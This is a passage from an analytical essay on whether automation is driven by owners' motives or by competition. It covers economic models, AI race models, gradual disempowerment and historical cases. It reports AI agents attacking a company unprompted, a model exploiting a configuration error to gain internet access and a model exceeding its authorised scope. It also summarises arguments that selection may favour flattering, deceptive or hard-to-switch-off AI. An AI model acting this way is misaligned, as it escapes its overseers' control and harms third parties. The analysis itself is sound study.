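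The model also has no central bank that might cut interest rates when spending falls, and no foreign customers. Its remedy, a tax on each automated task, depends on how much spending is lost, which nobody has measured. The paper suggests looking for industries where profits fall while firms save money through mass layoffs, starting with customer support, software services and bank back offices. It concedes that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to test the idea. Even if it were, the evidence would be hard to interpret, because profits and employment also fall together in an ordinary recession.

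### Survival without the profit motive

*Selection* is the growth of firms, states or practices that do well against rivals and the decline of the rest, whatever their motives. The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that owners know too little about the future to maximise profit, even if they want to. The firms that survive are those that made a profit, whether by calculation, imitation or luck. He compared firms to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be driving later, without knowing anything about the travellers' reasons.

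Gary Becker (1962) reached a similar conclusion in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* by considering budget limits. He argued that people who choose on impulse or out of habit still respond to prices on average, because prices limit what they can afford. The same applies to a firm whose owner doesn't care about profit, since she must still pay her bills.

The kind manager gave up profit to keep her worker on at $60,000 a year. If competition pushes the market price down to the cost of the machine, she loses money on each unit the worker makes. In this table, the worker still makes 20,000 units a year at a cost of $3.00 each, while the machine's cost per unit starts at $2.70 and falls by 20% a year. The table leaves out other costs.

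| Year | Market price per unit | Loss on the worker that year | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.70 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 2 | $2.16 | $16,800 | $22,800 |
| 3 | $1.73 | $25,440 | $48,240 |
| 4 | $1.38 | $32,352 | $80,592 |

If the firm has $50,000 in reserve for each worker, it runs out of money early in the fourth year. After that, the manager can't keep the worker unless somebody else pays, even if she is willing to give up the whole $3.00 a unit. Giving up that much would have kept him in his job permanently if the firm had no rivals.

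Selection can transform an industry even if no owner changes her mind. Suppose firms that automate have 5% of a market, and their sales grow 10% a year faster than those of firms that don't. The ratio of the two groups' sales starts at 5 to 95, so it must rise 19-fold before each has half the market. That takes ln 19 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 31 years.

| Yearly growth advantage | Years to reach half the market | Years to reach 90% |
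|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 260 |
| 10% | 31 | 54 |
| 50% | 7 | 13 |

With an advantage of 10% a year, the automating firms would still have only 12% of the market after ten years, and an observer might conclude that owners' values were protecting the workers. The size of the advantage depends largely on how easily successful firms can expand. A manufacturer has to build another factory, while a firm that sells software translations can take on thousands of customers using rented computers. An advantage of 50% a year is therefore more plausible for the software firm, though few firms sustain such growth for seven years.

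An employer who is devoted to her workers may still have to close if her customers leave for a competitor that uses machines. Her workers then lose their jobs to machines she never bought. Counting only the firms that replace their own staff would miss these job losses.

Selection requires some firms to expand. An owner who automates, keeps the same customers and uses the time saved for leisure takes no business from anyone. If Weber's young cloth merchant had been content with a few loyal buyers, the older merchants could have kept their leisurely way of working. But one ambitious merchant was enough to force the others to change, so the drive for productivity could matter in that trade even if very few people had it.

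The game and selection can reinforce each other. The firm that alone held back from automating made 0.038 less per task than it would have in a sector without automation, while its rivals made 0.023 more. If firms fund expansion from profits, the rivals grow faster. Goodwill may therefore lead an owner to resist the incentive to automate but still leave her firm exposed to selection.

In the game, warning owners that they are collectively destroying their own sales changes nothing, because each already knows it and still gains by automating. Under selection, some owners may act on the warning, but those who ignore it then take over the industry. The game also implies that owners lose by automating so much, whereas under selection, a method that spreads because it is cheaper may benefit nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

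### Firms with room for kindness

Many firms face weak competition, which gives them some slack. A patent, a good location or loyal customers can let an owner pay for things that her rivals can't afford. The chief executives without business degrees who shared profits with their workers evidently had such slack.

The more slack a firm has, the longer it can protect a worker. Suppose the kind manager's firm owns its building outright, while its rivals pay rent that comes to $1.00 a unit. If the rivals use machines and charge just enough to cover their costs, she can keep the worker and match their price without a loss for about 16 months, until the machine costs less than $2.00 a unit. Whether she uses the advantage this way depends on her values.

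The $1.00 has an opportunity cost, because she could rent the building to someone else. That makes the firm attractive to a buyer who would rent out the building and dismiss the worker. If shareholders own the firm and can sell to the highest bidder, she may be able to keep the worker only until the next offer. A family or charitable foundation that owns the firm can refuse to sell.

Slack is therefore evidence that owners' motives can matter, but it protects workers unevenly. The protection is greatest where firms are profitable and owners are secure. It is smallest in trades such as contract cleaning, where clients can change suppliers over a small difference in price and even a very generous contractor may have no money to spare for keeping workers.

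### When displaced workers find new work

Firms that automate can also create work. Data centres need people to build them and supply them with power, and customers who pay less for one thing can spend the difference on another. In the Layoff Trap model, the effect of new work depends on *η*, the share of lost wages that people replace. If they replace all their lost wages, *ℓ* is zero, and a firm automates 70% of its tasks whether it decides alone or with its rivals. There would then be no over-automation, though many people would still have to change jobs.

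If new jobs pay better than the old ones, the result reverses and competition produces too little automation. For example, when displaced workers earn 1.2 times their former wages, each automated task adds 0.10 to the sector's sales, but a firm that decides alone receives only a tenth of that. It automates 71% of its tasks, while firms deciding together would automate 80%.

The paper argues that this is unlikely and cites evidence that displaced workers suffer large and persistent losses of earnings. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found such losses in 1993 among American workers who had held their jobs for years. But this evidence covers only the people who lost jobs, not total spending. New work may make up for the lost spending even if displaced workers never recover, for example if a dismissed clerk earns less as a driver while a graduate earns a good salary in an occupation that did not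 exist before.

Selection among firms can explain why those that automate take over a market, but not how many people work in the economy afterward. It is compatible with total employment either rising or falling.

### Customers, investors and the pressure they create

Competition threatens firms only if customers want lower prices or investors want higher returns. If enough customers paid extra for human work, competition would favour the firms that kept their workers. Someone who blames human nature could therefore argue that competition merely passes on what people want, and that the greed is the buyer's rather than the owner's.

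But a parent who picks the cheaper of two similar coats usually isn't acting out of greed, and neither was the nurse with a pension fund. Wanting to pay less is a basic disposition, like an owner's dislike of bankruptcy.

Competition is a cause of automation in its own right if workers' spending matters as much as the game assumes. In the game, a sector with one firm automates 35% of its tasks and a sector with ten automates 66.5%. The owners, workers and customers want the same things in both sectors, and only the number of separate decisions differs. In the selection example, customers' preference for a lower price is the main cause, and competition determines how quickly firms have to respond to it.

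Customers could keep the worker in his job at little cost to each of them. When the machine first appears, his products cost 30 cents more per unit than the machine's. If a thousand customers each buy 20 units a year, they buy everything he makes, and each pays an extra $6. That adds up to $6,000 a year, while losing the job would cost him about $15,600 a year. Many people might agree to pay $6 to save his job if asked directly. In a shop, however, they see the two prices but not the worker, and a customer who pays the higher price cannot be sure that the other 999 will too.

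## Rivalry between AI developers and states, and the loss of human control

No legislature can bind both the United States and China the way it can bind rival firms. States also risk more than firms do, because a state that loses a war may never recover its territory, while a firm that automates slowly loses sales gradually and can often win some of them back. Governments and the companies that develop the most powerful AI therefore have a strong incentive to hand decisions over to AI, even when they would rather make those decisions themselves.

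An air force, for example, might require an officer to confirm each target before its interceptors fire at an incoming missile, which takes her two minutes. If a hostile neighbour buys faster missiles and the warning time falls from ten minutes to one, the air force must let a computer decide or accept that the missile will land before the officer can confirm the target. Its generals face this choice whether or not they trust computers. They can keep the officer's check only if the country could survive the strike and respond afterwards, perhaps because its own missiles are on submarines. Being able to survive a strike gives the officer time to think, much as owning her building let the kind manager keep her worker.

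AI developers face a slower version of this choice. Testing and supervising a new system take time. A developer that skips some of this work gets ahead but leaves more decisions to a system it understands less well.

### How a race reduces care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

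A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. *μ* depends on the technology. At *μ* = 1, the least capable team could only just match the most capable by dropping every precaution while the other dropped none.

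Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse/μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it *ε/n*. It stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

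*s = μ / (en)*, or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

With *μ* = 1, this gives the following risks of disaster.

| Number of teams | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Adding teams makes each one less careful, because it is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by building a dangerous system. The enmity between teams, *e*, matters just as much. Two teams take full precautions if *e* is 0.5 or less, but ten teams do so only if it is 0.1 or less.

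Attitudes can therefore decide the outcome of a race, whereas they could hardly do so in a market where cheaper rivals bankrupt a generous owner. Even one team's goodwill can reduce the risk. If one of two teams stops caring who wins, and the other remains fully hostile but knows of the change, the friendly team takes full precautions. The hostile team can then win while taking more precautions itself, and by the same reasoning its safety level rises from 0.50 to 0.82. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, although the friendly team wins only a third of the time. With one friendly team among ten, the nine hostile teams would still race one another, and the risk would fall only from 90% to about 89%.

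Enmity need not come from bad character. A greedy team minds losing because it wants the profits, and a power-hungry team minds because someone else will give the orders. A team that wants neither profits nor power may mind because it thinks its rival is a tyrant. If their enmity is equal, all three cut precautions to the same extent, so an observer can't tell a team's motive from how it races.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Two teams with *e* = 0.5 take full precautions as long as neither knows who is ahead. If each knows both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from zero to 42%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts precautions to keep it. Adding more teams usually increases the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more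 than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

The model has one race and one prize, whereas real developers release one system after another and can learn from accidents. It also leaves out customers, who may avoid a system that ignores instructions. In the model, every team knows exactly how dangerous its own carelessness is, but a real developer who wrongly thinks the technology is safe would cut precautions even without rivals.

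### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The decisions of the two leading American developers in 2026 are a fairly good test of whether motive or rivalry better explains what developers do, because both companies tightened and loosened their own limits within a year. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

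A month earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read it as a commitment to keep racing, because Amodei said others would go ahead regardless. According to Quartz, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap".

In July, employees of AI laboratories published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. That month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

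In September, Amodei took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that two things had convinced him that developers must slow down: AI was improving drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm that was equally out of control but more capable could have caused a catastrophe. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Amodei warned that some kinds of agreement are legally difficult and that companies would need government support for them.

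Rival developers were more receptive than governments. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

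Later that month, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

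On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier" to improve later ones. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also wanted Congress to impose a 60-to-90-day wait on the whole industry.

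Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. They wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, and developers could relax those limits as safety improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

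### Whether the leaders had a choice

The delays suggest that rivalry left these companies some choice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay used up nearly half of its lead. Google did not wait and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker noted. Anthropic was able to delay because it had a lead, but a company three months behind might have judged the same six weeks ruinous.

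Amodei was in charge both when Anthropic dropped its promise and when it delayed training nine months later, so a lasting trait of his can't explain the change. He says his beliefs about the danger had changed. Pressure from rivals doesn't fully explain the February decision either. Anthropic gave up a rule that would have bound it, but it could still choose to hold back, and it withheld a model called Mythos from February until June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company much of its lead of several months.

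Critics suspected that the companies wanted money and were using safety as a sales pitch. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models might not appeal to buyers. *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) pointed out that Amodei's November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the original training date. In October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, describing it as a business risk, and it released new products ten days before the listing.

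These are good reasons to doubt the announcement's timing, but weaker reasons to doubt the delay. The blogger himself believes Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but he doesn't attribute this to the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

A developer's request for a law doesn't reveal its motive either. Like the Staffordshire potteries, it might want to restrain its rivals or to burden the smaller ones. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules which only firms with large legal teams can follow would let incumbents shut out everyone else. But a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden the leader most, because a follower that is only catching up might not have to wait at all, so a leader that cared only about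 staying ahead would probably have proposed something else.

The restraint was real but small. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an estimate that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year before. If that is right, even a complete six-week stop would leave a year's progress at about 1.8 times the previous year's. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued, so the stop was only partial.

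Amodei thinks rivalry can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff gives companies a reason to adopt practices that good engineers care about, and engineers' values affect firms they never join. But Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that its standard of safety is still far too low.

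The race model helps explain why the laboratories could support one another's proposals while governments did not. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the model's terms, he has fairly low enmity towards other American developers and high enmity towards the Chinese government. Even if that enmity rests on a sound judgement about the Chinese government, it would make him less willing to wait.

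The model also gives a reason to doubt OpenAI's decision to publish its progress on a technical measure that the company treats as a rough IQ for AI models. Rivals who can see exactly how close they are may cut more corners. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, whereas real companies could use such a measure to decide when everyone must stop and prove that their safeguards work. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's hope that shared standards will spare cautious companies a "competitive disadvantage". If evaluators reported on a company's precautions without revealing its capabilities, rivals wouldn't learn from the reports how close they are.

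Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams as another way to reduce the risk. But merging would leave fewer people in charge of the technology. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman defend competition partly because it prevents that concentration of power.

The leaders seem to have had weeks or months to spare, and to have used some of that time. Their motives affected what they did with it. The amount of time they had depended mostly on how close their rivals were.

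### When institutions need people less

A race could end in a sudden disaster, or a few people could use obedient machines to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace them in each. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

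They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, so they have had to keep many people healthy, educated and reasonably willing. If machines do all this better, institutions will need people less, and votes and strikes will lose much of their force.

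In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and pay has made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms make what people want largely because people earn the money to buy it. If AI did most of the work, that money would go to the owners of machines, and perhaps increasingly to running the machines. People might still live well on dividends or state benefits but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford food even while the economy grew fast.

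Expectations could speed this up. A student who thinks that software will do most translation in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning Japanese. If enough students reason this way, agencies can't find translators and must rely on the software even where it is worse. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire a person, but face few such obligations when they use AI.

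Governments depend on people in a similar way. If a state collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages, a month-long general strike costs it nearly $7 billion. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and wages bring in only $10 billion, the same strike costs less than $1 billion, and the government can more easily ignore it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which often listen less to citizens because they don't need their taxes. Replacing soldiers and police officers with machines also makes citizens easier to ignore.

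The argument is more speculative for culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so a custom that destroyed its community usually died out with it. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, and a harmful idea might spread among them without healthy human followers. The paper's example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of text could lead even another company's model into similar behaviour. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, so the case shows only that AI behaviour can pass to later models in this way.

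A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to make up for people's loss of economic power. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. That would leave them more exposed if the government turned against them. Companies that grow rich by replacing people could also spend some of the money lobbying against the tax.

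This account doesn't require anyone to be greedy or to want power over others. A minister who wants shorter hospital queues and a lonely person who wants someone to talk to both have good reasons to give AI a role that people used to fill. The account's weakest point is its assumption that people will run out of useful work. Pay kept its share of income through a century of tractors, assembly lines and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, while AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work. If new jobs that people do better than AI keep appearing, most of the argument fails, because employers and governments will still need people.

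### Processes that run on whoever takes part

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had already described this kind of danger in general terms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process leads to much the same result whoever takes part in it. In his main example, companies adopt AI managers because these are faster and cheaper, and then trade mostly with one another. Each AI manager competently pursues its own company's production goals, but together they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, until people can't survive. If one company withdraws, another takes over its customers.

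Critch shifts attention from the participants to the process. Making one company's AI harmless does little good if another company takes its place, so a remedy has to change the incentives. His definition also gives a way to measure how much the participants' character matters. In a race of two, one friendly team cuts the risk of disaster by 38 percentage points, so that race is not agent-agnostic. In a race of ten, one friendly team cuts it by about one point, which makes the race very close to agent-agnostic. A process that continues despite a change in any one participant may still stop if all of them change.

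In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition will shape AI systems through natural selection, because the systems vary, developers copy features from one generation to the next, and some versions spread more than others. For example, a company might test twenty versions of an assistant each month and keep the two that users return to most often. If users return more often to versions that flatter them, later versions will flatter more, even though nobody asked for it. Hendrycks feared that the same process would favour systems that deceive people or are hard to switch off, if such systems also won customers or battles.

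In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focused on the incentives of people who remain in charge. They compared AI with oil, which can make rulers rich without an educated or contented population. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling and expects an extra $300,000 in taxes over the child's career. If AI reduces the expected gain to $50,000, a government that cares only about revenue closes the school, while one that cares about children keeps it open at a net cost of $100,000 per child. Rulers' motives then matter more, because treating citizens well no longer pays for itself.

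Oil has not had this effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and its citizens kept control of the revenue. Norway's case suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, whereas a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

### Votes, assistants and the speed of selection

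The simplest reply to all these arguments is that people own the machines and choose the governments. An AI manager works for shareholders, who can replace it, and voters can elect a party that promises to tax or ban it. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work and no military service, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections and ownership may continue, but doubt how much control they will give people. A minister may keep the right to reject a law drafted by AI but be unable to understand it without asking another AI. The loan officer was in a similar position when she could no longer judge an application herself. Shareholders could replace an AI manager that outperforms every human candidate, but they would lose money, and rivals that kept theirs would gain. Pensioners' votes count only because election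 results are respected by officials and police officers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Legal control is a strong protection while people carry out the law. It is hard to know how well it would work if machines did, because no country has tried it.

A second objection is that AI could help people act together. The thousand customers could each have paid $6 a year to save a worker's job, but they had no way to know whether the others would pay. If each had an AI assistant, the assistants could agree within seconds that each customer would pay only if all the others did. Rival developers could use similar tools to check that nobody had broken a joint limit on training. Arguments from competition generally depend on agreement being difficult, so easier agreement would weaken them considerably.

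AI assistants would not help everyone equally. Companies could use the same tools to fix prices or organise lobbying, and they can afford better ones. Some customers would tell their assistants to find the lowest price, and an agreement among customers would fail if it depended on them. A tool for verifying a limit between hostile states is useful only if both allow inspection. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an AI which faithfully serves its user is not enough, because users under competitive pressure will ask it to help them compete. Whether assistants help people escape the race depends on how many users want to stop competing and can prove that they have.

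Hendrycks's argument is more open to the objection that selection needs variation and time. If a few companies make nearly all the powerful systems and run millions of identical copies, there is little variety to select from. People also choose which versions to copy. Breeders have made dogs friendlier to people than wolves are, and developers could select AI systems for honesty in the same way. But breeders also produced pugs that struggle to breathe, because buyers liked flat faces. People select for the traits they notice and pay for, and skilful deception is hard to notice.

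People have less time to respond to changes in AI models than to changes in firms, which may need decades to take over a market. If developers train a new generation of models every four months, they will produce 30 generations in ten years. A compulsory 90-day wait before each model helps to build the next would lengthen the cycle to about seven months and reduce the number of generations to 17. This would give people more time to examine each generation before copying it. But if they keep choosing whichever version wins the most customers, the models will develop the same features a few years later.

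## The historical record: the same human nature, different outcomes

People's characters presumably change little from year to year, so greed alone cannot explain why farmers in one county suddenly buy machines while their neighbours do not. Economists have studied several cases where workers became scarce for reasons that had little to do with their employers' characters.

### Farm work after the braceros

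From 1942, the United States admitted Mexican men, called braceros, for seasonal farm work. The government ended the programme in December 1964, hoping that American farm workers would get more jobs and better pay once almost half a million braceros had gone. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether this happened by comparing states according to how heavily their farms had relied on braceros. They detected no effect on farm wages or employment.

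This is surprising, because employers usually have to pay more when many workers leave. Suppose growers employ 100 pickers at $1.00 an hour and 40 go home. If only people can pick the crop, growers bid against one another for the remaining 60, and the wage might reach $1.40 before enough growers stop bidding. But if a machine can do one picker's work for $1.05 an hour, no grower will pay a person more than that. Machines then do the work of the missing 40, and wages rise by at most 5%. So the lack of a pay rise is indirect evidence that growers mechanised.

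The working-paper version, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), gives two important reasons wages did not respond: growers adopted methods that needed less labour, and they changed which crops they grew. California's canning tomatoes are the best-known example. People still picked nearly all of them by hand in 1964, but machines harvested nearly all of them by 1970.

The main doubt is that wages may have risen by too little to detect. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had also been working for years on a tomato harvester and a tomato tough enough to survive it, so growers might have bought the machine before long even if the braceros had stayed. But growers presumably wanted profit as much in 1963 as in 1965, so greed does not explain why they bought it when they did.

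### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In the spring of 1927, the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Many Black labourers and sharecroppers left the land and never returned. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) covers 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, and compares flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had been similar before the flood.

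By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen by about 14% in flooded counties relative to unflooded counties. Flooded counties had no clear lead in farm equipment at that point, but by 1940 the value of their equipment had grown by about 46% relative to unflooded counties, after allowing for differences in geography. By 1970, it had more than doubled by the same comparison.

The gap between flooded counties and others widened for decades, which suggests that the flood did more than wreck old equipment that farmers then replaced with newer models. If replacement explained the gap, it should have been widest soon after the flood and then closed as other counties renewed their own equipment. Hornbeck and Naidu also found no similar change in counties near other large Southern rivers. The main doubt concerns the later figures, because the New Deal and the mechanical cotton picker could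 have affected flooded counties differently. The researchers' results held when they allowed for New Deal spending, but they acknowledge that other causes become harder to rule out as time passes.

The planters had not wanted this change. They asked the Red Cross to send workers back from the refugee camps, and in May 1927 the National Guard whipped 21 Black workers for trying to escape from a camp. Farmland did not rise much in value after the flood, so few buyers can have expected mechanised farming to be much more profitable. Greed gave the planters a reason to keep people in the fields while they were cheap and could not easily leave, and a reason to buy tractors once they had left.

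The Delta & Pine Land Company, by contrast, which owned one of the country's largest cotton plantations, tried tractors in the early 1930s but did not adopt them until the Second World War, because the public would have blamed such a large employer for the resulting unemployment. Concern for its reputation kept people in work for about a decade, regardless of how its managers felt about them.

### Ageing and robots

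*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compares countries whose workforces aged at different speeds. It measures ageing by the ratio of older to middle-aged workers, because people aged 36 to 55 do much of the manual factory work that robots can take over. Countries that aged faster adopted more robots and developed more automation technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. Within the United States, local areas that aged faster had more businesses and jobs connected with robots.

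Germany, Japan and South Korea have old or rapidly ageing populations, but they also have large car industries, which use many robots, so ageing may not explain their automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to address this by predicting ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which later robots could not have affected. The main doubt about the result is that low birth rates may still go with other lasting features of a country. Differences between industries are more persuasive. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing led to more automation in industries that relied on middle-aged workers and in those with more tasks that machines could do, a pattern that a national enthusiasm for robots would not easily produce.

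These cases are better evidence about why employers automate than about displacement. Braceros whom the government had sent home and sharecroppers who had moved to Chicago did not lose their jobs to the machines that later did the work. But once a machine exists, employers can also use it to replace people who stayed. Historians still disagree about how much the cotton picker drove the remaining workers off Southern farms and how much it replaced workers who were already leaving.

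### What a constant can still explain

Human nature may still explain why Californian growers, Mississippi planters and German manufacturers all responded to a shortage of workers by turning to machines.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, makes a similar argument about housing in an essay that Drago quotes in *Technocalvinism*. Economists warn that giving away people's spare houses would weaken the incentive to build new ones. Barnett points out that this incentive exists only because people are selfish, in that few will pay for a house somebody else gets to live in. By the same reasoning, growers turn to machines during a shortage of pickers only because they care about their own harvest.

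But this much self-interest is a basic disposition, like not wanting to go bankrupt, and is much weaker than greed. None of these studies measured whether greedier growers mechanised sooner than neighbours who were short of the same workers, so they can't show that greed mattered.

### How the Amish decide on a technology

People don't always respond to incentives in the same way. The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people who live mostly in the United States, have refused several cheap and useful machines for about a century. They belong to church districts of roughly 20 to 40 families, each with its own *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules for daily life.

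A new device often enters an Amish community when one member starts using it. Ministers and neighbours watch what happens and may object if it seems likely to weaken the community. Members meet twice a year, before communion, to affirm the rules, and a serious disagreement can delay communion until they settle it. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, in *The Riddle of Amish Culture*, describes the resulting rules as bargains with modern life. Many districts forbid a telephone in the house but allow one in a hut shared by several families. A farmer may use a tractor engine to power machinery at the barn while horses pull his equipment in the field. One objection to field tractors is that they would leave less work for family and neighbours, so these rules partly protect people from displacement.

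Baptism makes the rules enforceable. Amish people choose it as young adults and promise to obey the church. If a baptised member buys a car, the ministers ask him to give it up and confess. If he refuses, the church can expel him, and other members may then refuse to eat at the same table or do business with him. An Amish farmer may want a tractor as much as anyone else, but if he buys one and refuses to give it up, he could lose his friends, many of his customers and much of his contact with his family.

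Well over half of Amish children join the church, and most of the adults grew up in it. It is unlikely that so many were born with different characters from their neighbours. Those who stay may still be unusually willing to do without machines, because people who dislike the rules can leave before baptism without being shunned.

Competition still affects the Amish. Land is expensive, and many Amish men have left farming for carpentry, building or small workshops, where districts often allow more machinery. Their customers may pay extra for Amish furniture, and the United States defends them although they refuse to fight. A country of Amish farmers with a hostile neighbour would be much more vulnerable.

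### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon made large numbers of them, and rival warlords used them in the civil wars of the following decades. A gun let a peasant with little training kill a samurai who had practised with the sword since childhood, much as a machine lets an unskilled worker replace a craftsman.

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan deliberately went back from guns to the sword under the Tokugawa family, which had defeated its main rivals by 1615 and ruled until 1868. The Tokugawa government concentrated gunmaking in a few places, required licences and ordered fewer guns over time. Perrin thought the samurai disliked a weapon that made their skill worthless, and that they valued the sword as a work of art and a mark of rank. He also noted that Japan was hard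 to invade, so its rulers could safely make that choice.

Later historians have disputed much of this. David Howell's "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) shows that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to hunt and to scare wild boar away from crops. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. Japan therefore kept its guns, but it stopped improving them for war and seldom fought with them. Peace explains most of this change, since armies without an enemy buy few weapons of any kind.

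The samurai's pride in their swords could last as long as nobody attacked. In 1853, an American squadron arrived with steamships and heavy guns to demand that Japan open its ports. Human nature had not changed, but Japan now faced a new threat from outside, and within 15 years its lords had imported large numbers of modern rifles. Some used them to help overthrow the Tokugawa.

### Why nobody clones people

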